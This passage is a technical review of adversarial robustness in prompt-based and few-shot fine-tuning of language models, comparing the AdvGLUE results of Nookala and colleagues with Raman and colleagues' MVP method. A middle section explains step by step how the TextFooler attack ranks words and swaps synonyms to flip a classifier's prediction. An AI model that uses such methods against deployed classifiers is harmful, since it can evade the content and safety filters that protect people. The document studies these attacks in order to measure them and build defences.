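Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is broader than HANS and the other challenge sets, which each test for one suspected shortcut. It contains misleading examples from 14 attack methods for five common language tasks. Nookala and colleagues used it in 2023 to compare four few-shot methods with fine-tuning on full training sets. The SST-2 figures quoted earlier come from this experiment. They concluded that fine-tuning with a prompt leaves a model less robust than full fine-tuning, and that adding unlabelled text or combining several prompts reverses this. The evidence that the two additions help is stronger than the evidence for the basic comparison with full fine-tuning.

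### Building AdvGLUE

GLUE is a collection of language tasks that researchers use to compare models. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) covers five of them, SST-2, QQP, MNLI, RTE and QNLI. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Wang, Xu and colleagues altered examples from these tasks with five word-level and five sentence-level methods, and added examples from four collections written by people or generated from hand-made templates.

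The word-level methods include TextFooler, BertAttack and TextBugger, which inserts typos. Three of the five sentence-level methods change a sentence's grammar, and the other two add distracting text, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". One template-based review reads "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying."

These types of example differ greatly in difficulty. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge on the full training sets, its accuracy was 67.6% on typing errors, 49.1% on distractions and 26.9% on inference pairs that people had written to fool earlier models. An AdvGLUE score averages over all these types, and about half of the test examples are word-level changes.

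The word-level attacks searched for examples that fool BERT, RoBERTa, or a voting ensemble of RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if it fooled all three and no more than 15% of its words had changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the collection if at least four of them chose the original label.

Automatic attacks often change the meaning of a text or confuse readers, but less often than Wang and colleagues suggest when they summarise around 90% of the generated examples as invalid. That figure also counts examples that failed for other reasons. For word-level attacks on SST-2, the filters removed 89.6% of the examples, but 61.5% of all examples were removed because they failed to fool the other models and 16.0% because too many words had changed. People saw the remaining 22.5% and rejected a little over half of them. On the other four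 tasks, they rejected between 58% and 71% of the examples they saw.

Some ambiguity remains after filtering. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority label on 85% to 92% of the filtered examples, depending on the task. The filter required four out of five people to agree, so this figure could hardly be much below 80% and is weak evidence of how clear the examples would be to a new reader.

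Wang and colleagues divided the collection into a public development set of 738 examples and a hidden test set of 4,978. Researchers have to upload a model to a server to get a score on the hidden set.

### How the four methods work

Nookala and colleagues adapted ALBERT-xxlarge with K = 64 and averaged five runs. They report six tasks because MNLI has two evaluation sets, one with pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data ("matched") and one with pairs from other kinds ("mismatched").

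Classic-FT is ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier head.

LM-BFF, the method of Gao and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model on prompts that include worked examples. It adds a template with a blank to each sentence, then appends a similar labelled example from each class, with the blank filled in. For a negative review, the input might be "No reason to watch it. It was ____. I loved the movie! It was great. The plot made no sense. It was terrible." The model learns to prefer "terrible" in the blank. Training takes 1,000 steps. At test time, LM-BFF runs the model on each sentence with several sets of worked examples and combines the predictions.

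PET (Pattern-Exploiting Training) is also prompt-based fine-tuning, but without worked examples in the input. Here, PET trained models for 250 steps on four combinations of template and label words and combined their predictions. For SST-2, one template put "Just ____!" before the review and another put "In summary, the movie was ____." after it, with "good" and "bad" as the label words.

iPET adds unlabelled text to PET in several rounds, called generations. Nookala and colleagues took two random samples of 64 labelled examples per class and trained a model on each. Each model then assigned labels to unlabelled examples, and the other model trained on these "pseudo-labels" along with its own labelled sample. There were three generations, and the training set was meant to triple in each, with a limit of 500 unlabelled examples. On a two-class task, a sample of 128 labelled examples grows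 to 384 in the second generation, and the limit then leaves no room to triple it again.

### Average scores on the six tasks

The baseline is the fully fine-tuned model, which was trained on 2,490 (RTE) to 392,702 (MNLI) labelled examples per task. The last column of the table adjusts for chance. Four of the six tasks have two classes and two have three, so random guessing would average 44.4%.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
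|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% | 31% |
| Classic-FT | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% | 30% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% | 19% |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% | 38% |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% | 37% |

Classic-FT has the smallest relative drop only because its clean accuracy is so low (52.3% on matched MNLI), as in the RTE example earlier. After the adjustment for chance, it is no better than full fine-tuning. It also has the lowest adversarial accuracy of the five, so it would be a poor choice for a developer who expects hostile inputs.

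Compared with Classic-FT, LM-BFF's prompt and worked examples raised clean accuracy by 15 points but adversarial accuracy by only 0.4. On QQP, LM-BFF was 5 points better on clean questions but 11 points worse on adversarial ones. A developer who switched from a classifier head to LM-BFF would see a large improvement in ordinary tests, which would not show that accuracy on adversarial inputs had barely changed.

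The same problem appears on SST-2, where LM-BFF had clearly learned the task. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on clean sentences to 54.1% on adversarial ones, so it kept only about 9% of its above-chance accuracy. Full fine-tuning fell from 95.2% to 66.8% and kept 37%. The gap between the two models grew from 1.2 points to 12.7. Of the other few-shot methods, iPET kept 37%, PET 27% and Classic-FT 17%.

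SST-2 is not typical of all six tasks, however. Nookala and colleagues write that LM-BFF was less robust than full fine-tuning on four tasks, but in their table LM-BFF has a larger relative drop on only three: SST-2, QQP and RTE. LM-BFF had the smaller drop on QNLI and both halves of MNLI. The average drops differ by only 1.6 points (36.9% and 35.3%). LM-BFF has lower adversarial accuracy on every task, but it also has lower clean accuracy on every task.

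Whether iPET and PET improve on full fine-tuning also depends on the measure. Full fine-tuning has the highest average adversarial accuracy, at 59.3%, but only because of RTE, where it reached 73.0% and no few-shot method exceeded 58.8%. Without RTE, the averages are 56.6% for full fine-tuning, 58.1% for iPET and 57.9% for PET. PET had higher adversarial accuracy than full fine-tuning on four tasks and iPET on three. Overall, the two methods appear to roughly match full fine-tuning on adversarial inputs, but they score 11 to 13 points lower on ordinary ones.

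### Two different test sets

The full fine-tuning scores probably come from a different test set than the others. On every task, they match the ALBERT-xxlarge results that Wang and colleagues published in 2021 for the hidden set, apart from rounding. They are also the only scores without a standard deviation. Nookala and colleagues call their adversarial data the "AdvGLUE test set" in one caption, but they do not describe uploading their own models to the server.

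The QQP scores make it possible to check which set they used. QQP has both an accuracy *a* and an F1 score, and together these determine what share *t* of all test pairs are duplicates that the model found:

$$t = \frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

iPET's accuracy was 59.6% and its F1 score was 59.4%, so *t* is 0.594 × 0.404 / (2 × 0.406), or about 29.6%. Duplicates make up 125 of the 422 pairs in the hidden set, which is also 29.6%. If Nookala and colleagues had used that set, iPET would have had to find practically every duplicate, in a task where it found only about 82% on clean data. In the public set, 32 of 78 pairs are duplicates, and the same scores mean that iPET found about 72% of them, which is far more plausible. The calculation uses averages over five runs, so it is approximate, but it suggests that the few-shot models were tested on the public set.

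If so, the comparison with full fine-tuning uses two sets of examples with different label frequencies. On QQP, a model that always answered "not a duplicate" would score 59.0% on the public set and 70.4% on the hidden one. This does not affect comparisons among the four few-shot methods, because they share a test set.

### Changing K and the pre-trained model

Nookala and colleagues varied K, model size and model type separately for LM-BFF, on SST-2 and matched MNLI. They write that the relative drop "diminishes slightly" as K grows on both tasks. The table shows their accuracies with the relative drop calculated for each.

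| K | SST-2 clean | SST-2 adversarial | Relative drop | MNLI clean | MNLI adversarial | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 39.0% | 69.1 | 49.1 | 28.9% |
| 32 | 93.2 | 55.3 | 40.7% | 75.2 | 49.9 | 33.6% |
| 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42.4% | 76.7 | 47.1 | 38.6% |
| 128 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 37.6% | 80.8 | 51.7 | 36.0% |
| 256 | 94.7 | 63.1 | 33.4% | 83.2 | 53.6 | 35.6% |

On SST-2, the relative drop in accuracy grew up to K = 64 and then shrank. On MNLI, it was larger at K = 256 than at K = 16, mainly because clean accuracy rose by 14 points and adversarial accuracy by less than 5. On both tasks, the relative drop was largest and adversarial accuracy was lowest at K = 64, the setting of the main experiment. LM-BFF might therefore have compared better with the other methods at another value of K, but Nookala and colleagues did not vary K for those methods.

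The accuracy of the smallest ALBERT, with 12 million weights, fell from 85.6% on SST-2 to 34.2% on the adversarial version, a relative drop of 60%. The drop was 59% at 18 million weights, 49% at 60 million and 42% at 235 million. On MNLI, the relative drop was 37% for the smallest model and 39% for the largest, but the smallest model's adversarial accuracy of 32.9% is about what guessing would give. The largest model is clearly better on both tasks, but its relative drop is smaller only on SST-2.

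The type of model also made a large difference. With K = 64, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 89.8% on SST-2 to 29.9% on the adversarial version, while RoBERTa-large's fell from 93.5% to 58.8%. BERT's result is partly due to how AdvGLUE was built, since many of its examples were chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT-large on the full data, using different random seeds from those of the models they had attacked, it still reached only 33.0% on the adversarial SST-2 sentences. RoBERTa did well even though examples were chosen to fool it too, so the choice of examples can't explain the whole gap. Nookala and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the gap comes from pre-training, because RoBERTa learned to restore whole hidden words and BERT learned to restore pieces of them.

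### Why unlabelled text and several prompts might help

iPET and PET raised average adversarial accuracy by 6.8 and 5.9 points compared with LM-BFF. Nookala and colleagues explain iPET's gain by the greater variety of sentences that the model meets in training. They cite earlier work on image classifiers, in which unlabelled images were about as useful as labelled ones for improving robustness. That work used adversarial training, though, and iPET trains only on ordinary sentences, so the parallel is loose.

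A simpler explanation would be that iPET used more labels. It draws two samples of 64 examples per class, and each model learns from the other's pseudo-labels. Up to 128 labelled examples per class can therefore influence the final models, compared with 64 for the other methods. With K = 128, LM-BFF's adversarial accuracy was 58.8% on SST-2 and 51.7% on MNLI, well below iPET's 65.9% and 60.3%. Even with K = 256, it reached only 63.1% and 53.6%. Extra labels can thus explain part of the gain but probably not most of it.

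The pseudo-labels probably taught the models little about MNLI. If they were about as accurate as the final iPET models were on clean data, roughly a quarter of them were wrong. Yet iPET's adversarial accuracy on matched MNLI was 13 points higher than LM-BFF's. This fits the idea that seeing more sentences matters, perhaps because a few hundred extra sentences make it harder for the model to rely on peculiarities of the original sample. Confirming this would require a comparison with the same number of extra sentences and correct labels, which Nookala and colleagues did not run.

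PET combines the predictions of models trained with different prompts, which are thought to make different mistakes, so some of the mistakes cancel out. Averaging helps less when the models err on the same inputs, and AdvGLUE is weighted towards such inputs because many of its examples had to fool three models to be included. PET still outperformed LM-BFF on five of the six tasks.

PET and LM-BFF also differ in other ways, so it is hard to credit the gain to the number of prompts. LM-BFF puts worked examples in the input and PET does not. On SST-2, LM-BFF uses "great" and "terrible" as label words, while PET uses "good" and "bad". LM-BFF also trains for longer. With eight examples per step, its 1,000 steps amount to about 62 passes through 128 training examples, compared with about 16 passes for PET's 250 steps. Long training on a small sample can strengthen a shortcut, as Utama and colleagues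 found on HANS, although most of the damage there came in the early passes. The experiment did not include a single-prompt version of PET, which would have separated the effect of the number of prompts from these other differences.

*SecPE* (2025) describes a system that runs several prompts on encrypted inputs and reports that combining them is more robust on AdvGLUE than LM-BFF on encrypted inputs. It uses the same ALBERT model, four template pairs and 250 training steps as the earlier comparison, so it mostly repeats that comparison rather than extending it to newer models.

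Neither PET nor iPET beat LM-BFF on every task. On RTE, LM-BFF had the highest adversarial accuracy of the few-shot methods, at 58.8%, ahead of iPET (58.1%) and PET (54.0%). On QNLI, PET scored 6 points higher than LM-BFF, but iPET scored 4 points lower. PET also requires training several models and running all of them on every input, while iPET needs unlabelled text from the same source as the task's data, which may be hard to find for a specialised task.

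### Sampling error and variation between runs

A score on a small test set is uncertain even if the model never changes, because another set of equally difficult examples would give a somewhat different result. For accuracy *p* on *n* examples, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives the size of each AdvGLUE set and its margin of error at 50% accuracy, which is close to most of the adversarial scores above.

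| Task | Public set | Margin (points) | Hidden set | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | ±8.1 | 1,420 | ±2.6 |
| QQP | 78 | ±11.1 | 422 | ±4.8 |
| MNLI, both halves | 283 | ±5.8 | 1,864 | ±2.3 |
| RTE | 81 | ±10.9 | 304 | ±5.6 |
| QNLI | 148 | ±8.1 | 968 | ±3.1 |

If the few-shot scores come from the public set, LM-BFF's 54.1% on SST-2 could be anywhere from about 46% to 62% on a larger collection of the same kind. The fall from 94.0% is far too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain a difference of 3 or 4 points from another method's score on a different set. The average over six tasks is more precise, with a margin of about 4 points on the public set, but that margin is still larger than the gaps between full fine-tuning and iPET (1.2 points) and between full fine-tuning and PET (2.1 points).

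Comparing methods on the same examples cancels part of the error that comes from the choice of examples, because a set that happens to be hard is hard for all of them. The variation between training runs then matters more. The standard deviation of adversarial accuracy over five runs was 0.9 points for LM-BFF on SST-2 but 9.9 points for iPET on QQP. The standard error of a five-run average is the standard deviation divided by √5, which is 4.4 points for iPET on QQP.

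Averaging over the six tasks reduces the standard error further. If the tasks vary independently, it is about 0.9 points for iPET's overall average and 0.7 for LM-BFF's. The 6.8-point gap between them is about six times its standard error of 1.1, so it is unlikely to come from chance differences between runs. Chance could explain the gaps of 0.9 points between iPET and PET and 0.4 points between LM-BFF and Classic-FT.

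Nookala and colleagues report two different adversarial accuracies for what appears to be the same setup, LM-BFF with ALBERT-xxlarge and K = 64 on matched MNLI. The accuracy is 47.1% in the main comparison and 51.6% in the comparison of model types. Both are averages over five runs, and the 4.5-point gap between them is larger than many of the differences between methods on a single task.

Newer models' scores also vary from run to run, and they vary more on small test sets. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 28.7% with a spread of 4.8 points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, and 84.9% with a spread of 0.3 points on MATH500, which has 500. These tests are not adversarial, but AdvGLUE's public sets are between the two in size.

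Nookala and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each method, because tuning would need more labelled examples. They used the settings of Gao and colleagues unless a method required otherwise. This is realistic for few-shot transfer, but settings that suit LM-BFF may not suit Classic-FT, whose clean scores on MNLI and RTE are low enough to suggest that it did not train properly. The fixed test set is another limitation, because nobody searched for adversarial examples against these particular models.

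### Later uses of AdvGLUE

Researchers still used AdvGLUE and its successors in 2025, mostly to test large language models (LLMs) that are prompted without task-specific training. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing LLM safety, includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts and reports the percentage that a model answers correctly. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests compressed LLMs on AdvGLUE++, a newer collection that uses attacks such as TextFooler and TextBugger, and reports the fall in accuracy in percentage points. LM-BFF on SST-2 would score 54.1% by the first measure and 39.9 points by the second, so the two papers' results can't be compared directly.

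Newer LLMs may have seen AdvGLUE in pre-training, because its public examples have been online since 2021 and the GLUE sentences behind them for longer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) looked for an effect of such exposure on GLUE and on ANLI, one of the human-written collections that AdvGLUE draws on. They tested eight LLMs and several fine-tuned models on inputs with the nouns removed or the words shuffled, and found no link between a model's exposure to a benchmark and its accuracy on the damaged text. Their strongest evidence came from 368 new items they wrote, which none of the models could have seen. They conclude that high accuracy on damaged inputs comes from shortcuts in the datasets and reflects the benchmark more than the model. A high score on AdvGLUE means something different, because the people who checked its examples could still recognise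 the correct label.

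## Prompts compared with a new classifier head under attack

On AdvGLUE, the prompt-based method LM-BFF was hardly more accurate than a classifier head and lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. Raman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base once with a classifier head and once with prompts, attacked both versions, and found the prompted one much more robust.

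### Averaging over several templates

Their method, model-tuning via prompts (MVP), is prompt-based fine-tuning with several templates at once. One of their test tasks was BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. For BoolQ, MVP adds four templates to the input: "Answer to the question is ____", "I think ____", "The answer is ____" and a blank with no words around it. The model scores "true" and "false" as fillers for each blank, and MVP averages the scores over the templates. The score of class *c* is

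$$s_c = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\;\max_{a\in A_c} z_t(a)$$

where *T* is the set of templates, *A*_c the set of answer words for the class, and *z*_t(*a*) the model's raw score for word *a* in template *t*. In the main experiments each class had one answer word, so the maximum had no effect.

Suppose that "true" leads "false" by 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 in the four templates, an average lead of 1.25. If an altered word turns the third lead into −1.0, that template would give the wrong answer on its own, but the average lead is still 0.875 and the prediction stays the same. An attack has to mislead several templates, or one very strongly, to change the prediction.

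The classifier head in the comparison was larger than the single output layer described earlier. For RoBERTa, it had a dense layer of 768 × 768 weights followed by an output layer of 768 × 2, about 591,000 randomly initialized weights in total.

### How TextFooler looks for a wrong answer

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, the attack behind most of the figures below.

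TextFooler ranks the words of the input by how far deleting each one lowers the model's confidence in the correct label:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X\setminus w)$$

Here *X* is the text, *X* \ *w* is the text without word *w*, and *F*_Y is the model's score for the correct label *Y*. If deleting *w* changes the prediction, TextFooler also adds the increase in the new label's score. It ignores common words such as "the" and "when".

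TextFooler then goes through the ranked words in order, collecting up to 50 near-synonyms for each. It drops those that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate similarity program. It then runs the model on the sentence with each remaining candidate substituted in. If any candidates produce a wrong answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. In one film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the classifier's prediction.

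When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on film-review sentences of about 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, and the attack ran the model an average of 166 times per sentence. When they replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Much of the drop therefore comes from how TextFooler ranks words by their importance to the model's prediction.

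The result also depends on how much of the text the attack may change. Raman and colleagues limited the attack to 10% of the words on most tasks, or two words in a sentence of 20. Under this limit, BERT kept 38.3% accuracy on SST-2. The experiment that gave 11.5% used a different collection of film-review sentences, but the limit probably accounts for much of the difference in accuracy.

### Accuracy on BoolQ and SST-2

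The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning on the full training sets, averaged over three runs and measured on 1,000 test examples. The adversarial training perturbed all embeddings except those of the template, in a single step.

| Method | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, TextFooler | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 80.6 | 28.2 | 93.6 | 40.2 |
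| Classifier head + adversarial training | 78.9 | 39.0 | 93.6 | 44.0 |
| MVP | 82.0 | 42.9 | 93.9 | 46.9 |
| MVP + adversarial training | 81.1 | 52.2 | 93.8 | 53.8 |

On BoolQ, the attack success rate was 65% for the classifier head and 48% for MVP. MVP without adversarial training also did better than the adversarially trained head, by 3.9 points on BoolQ and 2.9 on SST-2, and better than the more elaborate defences FreeLB++ and InfoBERT. Adversarial training improved MVP about as much as it improved the head on BoolQ, and more on SST-2, so MVP and adversarial training seem to address partly different weaknesses.

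MVP's advantage over a new head is smaller on SST-2 than on BoolQ, but it appeared under every attack that Raman and colleagues tried. Under BertAttack, MVP scored 78.1% on SST-2 and the head 70.3%. The advantage also appeared in other models. On BoolQ under TextFooler, BERT-base kept 31.1% accuracy with MVP and 21.8% with a head, while GPT-2 kept 28.7% and 20.2%. MVP also had much better clean accuracy on GPT-2 (72.5% against 61.0%), so part of its lead there comes from having learned the task better. All three models date from 2018 or 2019, so the figures are out of date as a guide to current systems.

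Running four templates makes each prediction about one and a half times as slow as with a head.

### Training on 60 examples and on 5% of the data

Most of this evidence comes from training on full datasets, not from few-shot transfer. Raman and colleagues also trained both versions on random samples of 0.05% to 10% of AG News, a collection of 120,000 news texts on four topics. With 60 examples, the smallest sample, the head hardly learned the task, while MVP did well. With 200 examples from BoolQ, the head did no better than random guessing.

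MVP trained on 5% of AG News was about as robust as a classifier head trained on all of it. Five per cent is 6,000 texts, or about 1,500 per class, far more than the 16 or 64 per class in the few-shot experiments. The result shows that MVP needs fewer labels for a given level of robustness, but not that a few dozen are enough.

The 60-example result may also make both methods look better than they are. Raman and colleagues chose the best point in each training run by its accuracy on a validation set, and for datasets without one they set aside 10% of the training data. For AG News that would be about 12,000 labelled texts. If the smallest runs used the same validation set, choosing when to stop took 200 times as many labels as the training itself.

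Because the head hardly learned the task from 60 examples, its lower adversarial accuracy there is weak evidence about its robustness. Comparing models at equal clean accuracy is more informative. Raman and colleagues plotted adversarial against clean accuracy for models trained on samples of different sizes. At the same clean accuracy, the MVP models were more robust on both BoolQ and AG News, so MVP has higher effective robustness, at least with a RoBERTa-base model and this kind of attack.

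### Random weights in the head

Why would a new head make a model easier to attack? Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, had proposed a mechanism for a related problem, the loss of accuracy on images from a different source. Their mathematical model is a network with two linear layers, *f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*, where *B* stands for the pre-trained weights and *v* for the new head. With training inputs *X* and correct outputs *Y*, the gradient for the pre-trained weights is

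$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The matrix *X* at the end means that every update is a combination of the training inputs. *B* therefore processes an input orthogonal to all of them exactly as before. The head, however, adapts to the new features that *B* produces for the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs then pass through old features and a head fitted to the new ones, which can cause large errors. A random head makes this worse because its large early errors produce large updates to *B*.

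As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head alone while the pre-trained weights stay fixed, then fine-tuning the whole model. They call this LP-FT, for linear probing followed by fine-tuning. On ten image datasets, they tested models on data from the training source and from a new source. On the new source, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59% accuracy, and training only the head averaged 66%. LP-FT scored about 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the new source and 1 point higher on the original source.

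To test whether the same idea explains attacks on text, Raman and colleagues built several versions of RoBERTa-base that start with different numbers of random weights. The table gives their accuracy under TextFooler. Clean accuracy ranged from 80.6% to 82.4% on BoolQ and from 93.7% to 94.7% on AG News.

| Version | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard head (dense layer and output layer) | 28.2 | 42.9 |
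| Output layer only | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| No new layers, word scores read from the summary vector that a head would use | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| LP-FT, output layer only | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| LP-FT with the random dense layer added | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| MVP, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| MVP, four templates | 42.9 | 51.4 |

Random weights seem to reduce adversarial accuracy. Removing the dense layer of 768 × 768 random weights raised it by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.8 on AG News, while clean accuracy barely changed. Adding the layer back to the LP-FT version lowered adversarial accuracy by 3.6 points on BoolQ and 2.3 on AG News.

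The feature-distortion account has weaker support. Fitting the output layer before fine-tuning (LP-FT) made almost no difference compared with starting it at random (37.5% against 37.4% on BoolQ, and 46.5% against 46.7% on AG News). If a random output layer seriously damaged the pre-trained features, LP-FT should have helped. The large layer in between mattered, but it does not fully explain MVP's lead. BERT's head in these experiments had only the small output layer, and MVP still beat it by 8.8 points on AG News and 6.3 on SST-2, almost exactly its lead over the larger RoBERTa head on the same tasks.

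*Lipsum-FT* (2024) also casts doubt on the mechanism, with fine-tuning experiments on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The starting values of the head considerably affected the result. But contrary to the theory, the features of familiar images did not change more than those of images from other sources, and on one group of datasets they changed less.

The weakness can also be in the pre-trained layers. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) examines BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic comments and traces successful attacks to attention heads, which are unrelated to the classifier head. They are units in each layer that determine which words influence one another. On one dataset, one attention head in each model was especially vulnerable, and switching off such heads helped the model recover. On another dataset, the weakness was spread over more heads. Fine-tuning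 with a classifier head may have caused these weaknesses, so the finding doesn't rule out that the classifier head is harmful, but it suggests that replacing it would not remove every weakness.

### Agreement with the pre-training task

Raman and colleagues offer a second explanation for the prompt's advantage. RoBERTa is pre-trained to fill in blanks, and MVP keeps that task, so fine-tuning may disturb less of what the model learned. To test this, they trained a RoBERTa-base with no pre-training, and the advantage disappeared. On BoolQ, the classifier head reached 67.0% clean accuracy and 14.8% under TextFooler, while MVP with one template reached 67.5% and 11.7%. On AG News, the two were within about a point of each other.

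The experiment shows that the benefit depends on pre-training, but it cannot separate the two explanations. The result would be expected if agreement with the pre-training task were the cause. It would also be expected if a random head were the cause, because a network without pre-training has no useful features for the head to damage.

In another test, the model had to fill the blank with the answer words "jack" or "john" instead of "true" or "false". Adversarial accuracy on BoolQ fell only from 42.9% to 42.1%, and on AG News, with four such names, from 51.4% to 50.3%. So the meaning of the answer words hardly matters when the model trains on thousands of examples. Gao and colleagues had seen a similarly small loss of clean accuracy with "cat" and "dog" and 16 examples per class, but neither group attacked a few-shot model with arbitrary answer words.

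Another version took its answer words from unused entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary. It had as many untrained weights as the small output layer, but its adversarial accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 37.4% for that layer. Raman and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that matching the pre-training task improves robustness. A simpler explanation is that this version averaged over four templates, while the output layer made only one prediction. With a single template, MVP scored between 35.9% and 38.5% on BoolQ depending on the wording, about the same as the small output layer. A template of two unrelated words, "Ruby emerald ____", gave 36.8%.

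On BoolQ, about half of MVP's lead over the standard head comes from avoiding the large random layer and about half from averaging. Raman and colleagues write that using several templates is "not the fundamental reason" for the improvement, which is true when MVP is compared with the standard head but not with the smaller one. On AG News, however, a single template still led the small head by about 2 points, so agreement with pre-training may help there.

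### Whether the attacked text still has the same answer

These scores count every change of prediction as an error. Raman and colleagues tested this assumption by showing 250 BoolQ items to graduate students in machine learning. TextFooler had altered 167 of the texts and fooled the version with MVP and adversarial training, and the other 83 were unaltered. The students gave the dataset's label for 85% of the unaltered texts and 74% of the attacked ones. They suspected tampering in 29% of the attacked texts and 6% of the unaltered ones.

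A rough calculation shows what this means for adversarial accuracy. Suppose that a share *v* of the successful attacks reversed the correct answer, and that the students judged altered texts as well as original ones. They would then agree with the old label 85% of the time where the answer had stayed the same and 15% of the time where it had reversed:

$$0.85(1-v) + 0.15v = 0.74$$

This gives *v* ≈ 16%. TextFooler had lowered this model's accuracy from 81.7% to 54.0%, so about 4 of the 28 lost points would be correct answers to texts whose true label had changed, and the model's real accuracy under attack would be nearer 58%. If the attacks instead made some texts so unclear that the students guessed, the same 11-point drop in the students' accuracy would mean that 31% of the successful attacks were unclear, or about 9 of the 28 points. Because the sample is small, the 11-point drop has a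 margin of error of about 10 points, so the correction could be close to zero or twice as large.

Raman and colleagues also report that 47% of the attacked texts were noticeably altered or no longer matched their label. That figure overstates the problem, since up to 21% of the unaltered texts would fail by the same standard.

Larger studies show that how well people can label altered text depends on the attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge reviews altered by nine attack programs. Participants chose the correct label for 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. They were right on 85.9% of the TextFooler reviews, not significantly below the originals, but on only 71.1% for BertAttack and 55.4% for two other programs, which is close to guessing. Raman and colleagues' BertAttack scores may therefore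 understate robustness on sentiment tasks more than their TextFooler scores do.

The task also affects how often an attacked text keeps its original label. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and attacked sentences, the two labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of inference pairs. A review usually expresses its opinion several times, but changing one word can change whether one sentence follows from another. If the premise mentions a "kid", then "a kid is running" may follow from it, but "a girl is running" does not. BoolQ questions are probably more like inference pairs, which would explain why the students' accuracy fell on TextFooler texts while the accuracy of the people reading reviews hardly did.

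Even careful checks of whether an attack preserves meaning can be too lenient. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask people whether two sentences are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who tried to fool a classifier by replacing words needed far fewer attempts than attack programs did, but preserved the meaning no better.

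Invalid examples lower every model's score, but they need not change the ranking unless attacks on one model are invalid more often. That may happen, because attacks must change more words to fool a more robust model. The students saw attacks on only one version, so their judgments can't rule it out. This bias would make MVP look less robust than it is, so it cannot explain MVP's lead.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

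Nookala and colleagues conclude that LM-BFF is less robust than a classifier head trained on the same number of examples, but Raman and colleagues recommend prompts whether the training set is large or small. Their experiments differ in at least six ways.

| | Nookala and colleagues | Raman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ALBERT-xxlarge | RoBERTa-base, also BERT-base and GPT-2 |
| Training data | 64 examples per class | Full training sets, and small samples of two tasks |
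| Prompt | One template, with worked examples in the input | Four templates, no worked examples |
| Head | A single output layer | For RoBERTa, a dense layer and an output layer |
| Attack | Fixed collection that people had checked | Live search against each model, unchecked |
| Main measure | Relative drop | Adversarial accuracy |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The head in the few-shot experiment had a small relative drop mainly because its clean accuracy was so low. In the experiments with full training sets, clean accuracies were almost equal, and MVP did better by either measure. Effective robustness would be the fairest comparison, but Nookala and colleagues varied the number of examples only for LM-BFF, so no two models with equal clean accuracy are available to compare.

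The choice of measure can't explain all of the difference in results, because MVP gained about 8 points of adversarial accuracy on average over a new classifier head, while LM-BFF gained almost none. LM-BFF's 11-point deficit on the adversarial QQP questions may be partly chance, since the standard deviations over five runs were 6 and 9 points.

The number of templates and the shape of the head explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. LM-BFF used one template and was compared with a head that had a single output layer. In the causal experiments on BoolQ, MVP with one template was no better than that kind of head, so a near tie is roughly what we would expect. PET, which combines four prompts as MVP does, beat the head in the few-shot experiment by 6.3 points on average. On this reading, the two studies agree that combining several prompts helps and that a single prompt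 has little advantage over a small head.

Data size alone is a less likely explanation. MVP kept its advantage over the head in small samples of AG News, and with 60 examples it had the larger lead in clean accuracy, as LM-BFF did with 64 per class. Prompts with few examples may still be weaker on inference or paraphrase tasks, for which Raman and colleagues ran no small-sample experiments.

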